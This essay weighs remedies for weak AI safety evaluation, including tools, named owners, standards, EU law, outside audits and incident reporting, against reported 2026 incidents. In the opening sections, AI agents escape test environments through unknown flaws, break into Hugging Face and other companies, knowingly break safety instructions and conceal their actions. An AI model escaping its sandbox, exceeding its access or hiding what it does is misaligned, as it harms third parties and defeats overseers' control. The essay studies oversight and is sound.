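*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief by the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the OpenAI case. The panel, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, considers the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of how people could lose control of AI. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it might happen. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together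 in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the incident mainly as a failure of the model rather than of corporate oversight. In their view, this makes corporate misbehaviour look like a technical mystery and neglects established rules on liability. The criticism is a little unfair, since the panel does mention the security lapses, but it fits OpenAI's timeline well. Staff had seen warnings for weeks, yet the tests continued. A better understanding of the model's goals would not by itself have established who had to stop the tests.

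Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended, which supports blaming the engineering. But OpenAI's environment was also supposed to be isolated, and its agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Better isolation would probably prevent most incidents of this kind, but developers can't rely on it alone if the model keeps looking for a way out.

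### Immature engineering or unusual openness?

Some of these organisations may look bad partly because they searched for problems and published what they found. Neither of the two affected companies that Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusion, so the public might never have heard of it otherwise. Anthropic also released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and urged other developers to search their records. A developer that doesn't search will have fewer incidents to disclose, just as a company without monitoring will report fewer failures in a survey.

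OpenAI's case is less clear. It did volunteer information about a separate incident on 20 July, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Hugging Face had announced the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so by then OpenAI could hardly have kept that incident secret.

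Outside reviewers have checked only part of OpenAI's account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a six-day study that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research group, carried out at OpenAI's premises. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings of May and June, so the public account of why staff let the tests continue comes mostly from OpenAI.

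Anthropic has agreed to a broader review by METR. The review has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the reviewers.

Many safety assessments have no outside check. The UN panel's July report noted that developers conduct many of the assessments themselves and called for stronger independent evaluation (UN News, 2026). Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that internal evaluation can't be sufficient. Developers have a commercial reason to launch, their testers are mostly adult technical professionals who may not anticipate how a child or a confused elderly person would use a product, and testing before release can't detect harms that build up over months of use. Williams and Scurrell point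 out that aviation and financial auditing require independent checks for similar reasons.

Their point about incentives is persuasive, but they do not compare the results of internal and external testing. The incidents of 2026 suggest that independence does not guarantee sound engineering. AISI is a government body with no product to launch, and an outside company built the environments in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. Outside evaluators need the same isolation, monitoring and rules for stopping a test as developers do.

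Immature engineering better explains why the incidents happened, because all three organisations have acknowledged that specific controls were missing. Openness helps explain why the public knows about the incidents, especially in Anthropic's case. A bank choosing a model should therefore not assume that a developer with no disclosed incidents is the safest supplier. It would learn more by asking how many test records the developer searched, whether anyone outside the company checked the search, and who had the authority to stop a test.

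## Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to make safety evaluation routine, but hardly anyone has measured whether they lead to safer products. The best direct evidence comes from a small experiment with a software tool that helps developers think of possible harms. The case for larger changes, such as naming a responsible executive or hiring outside auditors, rests on surveys and experience in other industries.

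### Tools that fit developers' work

Product teams are short of time and find general guidance hard to apply, so some researchers design tools for one product type, industry or stage of development. Deng and colleagues found proposals for such tools in 19 of the 161 papers they reviewed, and practitioners had helped to design many of the tools.

One remedy is Farsight, a tool that Wang and colleagues designed in 2024 with ten people who build prototypes of AI applications. As a developer writes instructions for a language model, Farsight shows news reports of related AI incidents. It also suggests who might use the product, whom it might affect and how it could harm them. The developer can edit these suggestions. At the online shop, the suggestions could become a first list of harms for the refund agent's tests.

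Wang and colleagues then tested Farsight with 42 prototype builders. After using it, participants were better at identifying potential harms on their own, and they found it more useful than existing resources. This is stronger evidence than a usability study provides, because the experiment measured a skill that safety evaluation requires. However, it did not follow any product to launch, and developers who can identify many harms may not have time to test for them all. Farsight may also miss unusual harms because it uses a language model to suggest them.

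The second case is a template for impact assessments, which are reports on what an AI system is for, whom it could affect and how the company will deal with the risks. Bogucka and colleagues designed it in 2024 with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. They then used it to write a report on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company, and showed the report to eight practitioners from that company and five compliance experts. These 13 people judged that it contained the information an impact assessment needs.

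That evaluation measured opinions of a document. It didn't test whether completing the template would lead a team to change its product, and a rushed team could easily treat the template as paperwork. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners worried that scarce time and money were turning responsible AI work into box-ticking.

There is better evidence that fitting a tool to developers' work increases its use. Early studies found that teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. By 2024, Madaio and colleagues were observing data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items to suit their own tools and procedures. Deng and colleagues note that academic tools often lack this fit because researchers tend to evaluate them away from the pressures of real development.

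Training is a more common recommendation, with more than a dozen papers in the review calling for changes to university courses and a similar number calling for training at work. One practical suggestion is to extend requirements engineering, which many software students already learn, to cover fairness and transparency. Madaio and colleagues found that practitioners also learn from mentors and coworkers, and urged companies to support this. Training should help teams that can't interpret their results, but the case for it is mostly expert opinion because there are so few controlled experiments.

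### Naming an owner

McKinsey recommends that companies make someone explicitly accountable for responsible AI. In its latest survey, organisations with clear ownership had an average maturity score of 2.6, against 1.8 for those without it. The best results came from organisations that gave the job to a specialist AI governance role or to an internal audit and ethics team.

The gap is large on a four-level scale, but it does not show that appointing an owner raises maturity. Organisations that spent at least $25 million on responsible AI also scored higher, and they could more easily afford a specialist to take charge. Suppose heavy spenders score 2.8 on average and other companies score 1.6, whether or not they have an owner. The published averages could then arise as follows.

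| | Heavy spenders | Other companies | Average maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 2.6 |
| No clear owner | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 | 1.8 |

In this example ownership has no effect. The real split is probably less extreme, so spending may explain only part of the gap. McKinsey could test this by comparing companies with similar budgets.

The effect could also run the other way, since a company with a large programme has more reason to put someone in charge of it. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, because governance is one of the five dimensions of the maturity score. If all five count equally, and naming an owner raises a company's governance score by two levels, its overall score rises by 0.4, which is half the gap, even if the company has not tested anything.

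Many companies already have some form of ownership for responsible AI. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, 52% of organisations had a multidisciplinary team for it, 46% had an ethics board or equivalent, and 25% had a dedicated top executive. Yet the average company had fully adopted only about a third of the technical measures relevant to it.

Naming an owner is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and addresses uncertainty about who can stop a launch or a test, a problem that both product managers and the 2026 incidents revealed. It will fail if the owner has a title but no authority or staff. Deng and colleagues found repeated reports that responsible AI teams were severely understaffed and that specialists had little job security. A bank should therefore give the owner of its release gate the power to block a launch and enough reviewers to run the test. It could also include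 evaluation in people's performance targets. Some companies have done this for documenting continuing model evaluation, and researchers found that it kept staff doing work they might otherwise have dropped.

### Voluntary standards

Two voluntary documents offer companies a common process. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how to manage AI through policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular review. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework has no official certification.

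According to Stanford HAI, 36% of organisations named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI work, and 33% named the NIST framework. Between 31% and 64% named neither, depending on how many named both. The documents have spread quickly for their age, but an organisation can be influenced by them without following them.

A bank that followed a standard would still have to make the hardest decisions itself. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define how it will check its AI systems and by what criteria, but the company chooses the criteria. One certified bank could allow its assistant 10 harmful answers in 10,000, and another could allow 100. The certificate would be useful evidence that both banks have a process, but it wouldn't show which assistant is safer.

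### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act goes further by making some testing compulsory, but most of the relevant duties have not yet begun. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new timetable after the July amendments. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same dates for the December 2026 changes and the main high-risk duties. According to ComplexDiscovery, the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, kept its original start date for full enforcement.

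| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's full enforcement role |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; transparency duties for older systems that generate synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI covered by existing EU product rules |
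| 2 August 2030 | Final date for systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk duties include testing against preset thresholds, which would give many companies a legal reason to build something like a release gate. But a credit-scoring system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could therefore launch in November 2027 and put off improvements, including safety improvements, to avoid triggering the duties.

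Orrick attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards, which are supposed to give companies an agreed way to show they comply, so the lack of agreed methods has held back the law as well as companies. Under the amendments, the Commission must ask Europe's standards bodies for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law. Companies that have fewer than 750 employees and fall under certain financial limits can use simpler documentation, a sensible concession to firms with small compliance teams.

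### Does regulation improve evaluation?

The evidence on regulation appears contradictory. Deng and colleagues found several studies in which practitioners called regulation a powerful way to secure money for responsible AI. Reuel and colleagues found that companies with more regulatory exposure had lower organisational and operational maturity. When BCG asked who primarily held organisations accountable for their use of AI, 87% of respondents named someone inside the organisation, and only 7.5%, or about 92 people, named external regulators.

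Much of the conflict disappears because the findings measure different things. Practitioners said that citing a possible fine helps them persuade managers, especially in companies with established legal departments. This is good evidence that regulation attracts attention. The findings on privacy also support this: European practitioners often said they had learned about responsible AI through the EU's data protection law, and privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' priorities. But attention doesn't guarantee competent testing, since even regulated companies often didn't assign qualified staff to fairness tests.

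Reuel and colleagues suggest that more regulation makes the work more complicated, but they also found that healthcare and life sciences companies scored highly, which they attribute partly to greater regulatory demands. The companies responded in early 2024, before the AI Act was in force, so their answers provide little evidence of its effects.

The survey's exclusion of companies that neither saw AI risks nor expected regulation could also produce a negative correlation. Suppose 100 companies expect regulation and 100 don't. In each group, half are attentive to risk and score 70 for maturity, while the other half are inattentive and score 30. Both groups average 50, so expecting regulation makes no difference. If the survey leaves out the 50 inattentive companies that expect no regulation, that group's average rises to 70, and the companies expecting regulation appear less mature. The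 real distortion was probably much smaller, because few large companies would say they face no AI risks, but it is still a reason not to read the correlation as an effect of regulation.

BCG's figure doesn't rule out a strong influence from the law, because the question was about who *primarily* holds the organisation to account. If a bank's board demands test results because it fears a fine, a manager could reasonably name the board. BCG also observes that regulations typically require policies and basic training, which are the parts of responsible AI that companies have developed most. However, McKinsey's latest survey found that some regulatory frameworks had less perceived influence than a year earlier.

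Regulation therefore probably gets companies to do what it specifies, which has mostly been writing policies and protecting personal data. Nobody has yet shown that it leads to better safety tests. The AI Act's high-risk duties will allow a fairer comparison. From December 2027, they will probably cover banks' credit-scoring systems but not their customer assistants, so researchers could compare how banks test the two kinds of system before and after that date.

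Legal liability can also make safety a priority, without requiring regulators to choose a test. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to look for faults itself. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Developers evidently take the risk seriously. But it is unclear which laws apply to harm caused by AI, so it is hard for a company to calculate how much testing is worthwhile.

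### Outside auditors and the White House accord

The largest recent commitment to outside checks is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

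Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the deadlines in the table below.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
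| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they include no deadline for the auditors to finish. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The dates they do include still have some value, because journalists and customers can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor.

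The companies must hire their auditors up to a month before they must set the standards the auditors will presumably apply. An auditor hired in December could help write the standards, but would then be checking its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this kind of conflict and objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the criticism is sound.

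Even without agreed methods, auditors could check a good deal.

| Question | Could an auditor answer it now? |
|---|---|
| Did the monitoring software cover every test? | Yes, from the company's records |
| Were the test machines cut off from the internet? | Yes, by trying to connect |
| Did staff respond to serious alerts in time? | Yes, if the company has set a time limit |
| Are the model's dangerous abilities low enough for release? | Only against the company's own threshold |
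| Will the model behave as well in real use as in tests? | No, because no reliable method exists |

The first three questions concern the kind of control that was missing in the 2026 incidents, and auditors can answer them with small samples. If 5% of tests lacked monitoring, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unmonitored test. Rare misbehaviour takes far more work to find. An auditor would have had to read about 55,000 random transcripts for the same chance of seeing one of the six break-ins in Anthropic's first search. Auditors should therefore probably start with the controls.

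Nobody has compared AI developers that have outside auditors with developers that don't. The argument for auditing draws mainly on other fields, such as financial reporting, where Desai notes that auditors spent decades developing standards of competence and independence. For AI agents, the American accountants' association AICPA and the certification company AIUC have begun to combine a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. This may suit deployers, whose products change often, but it is too new to have a track record.

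### Who would pay for shared evaluation?

Shared tests would let deployers divide work that most now do alone or not at all. Suppose ten banks each need 3,000 test questions, and each question takes 15 minutes to write and check. Working separately, each bank would spend 750 hours. If 2,400 of the questions suit every bank, the banks could divide those among themselves and spend 60 hours each. Each bank would then need another 150 hours for questions about its own products, for a total of 210 hours.

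Sharing the questions doesn't reduce the 100 hours needed to read the answers from each full test. A bank that tests every month would spend 1,200 hours a year reading answers, so shared scoring software could eventually save it more time than shared questions.

Every bank would prefer the others to pay for a shared test set. Publishing the questions would let non-payers use them, and model developers might also train on them. A members-only test set funded by subscriptions would avoid both problems, but small banks might not be able to afford it unless fees rose with bank size. A regulator could instead run the service and charge the whole industry. These arguments are based on cost because there is no published trial of such a scheme for banks.

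For frontier models, governments could pay for the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, NIST's AI centre, to evaluate models before release. The framework assumes a new industry of private assessors, but the institute argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier companies. Public funding would also mean that developers no longer pay their own examiners. However, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would have little effect if CAISI had too few staff.

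Incident reporting costs less and has clearly worked once. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the one at Hugging Face. According to Deng and colleagues, some company teams now keep databases of failures that users report. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office will receive reports of serious incidents from the providers it directly supervises.

BCG cites a 51% rise in reported cases in the AI Incident Database in 2025, but wider use of AI and greater press interest could account for much of it. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about incidents, and the lawsuit against OpenAI gives them another. Liability encourages a company to prevent harm but discourages it from telling competitors what went wrong. American aviation reduces this conflict with a confidential reporting system that NASA runs and the aviation regulator funds. Pilots can therefore report mistakes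 without sending them to the body that could punish them. A similar system for AI would need public funding and a host that developers trusted.

The table rates the evidence that each remedy improves safety evaluation.

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tools fitted to developers' work | Lack of time; abstract guidance | Moderate for spotting harms; untested on released products |
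| Training | Lack of skill | Weak; mostly recommendations |
| Named owner | Unclear authority to stop a launch | Weak; a correlation with several explanations |
| Voluntary standards | No common process | Weak; evidence of influence, not of results |
| Regulation | Low priority | Moderate for attracting attention; weak for better tests |
| Outside audit | Companies judging themselves | Weak for AI; some support from other industries |
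| Shared tests | Cost of building tests alone | Weak; an argument from cost |
| Incident reporting | Failures that other companies never hear about | Weak to moderate; one clear success |
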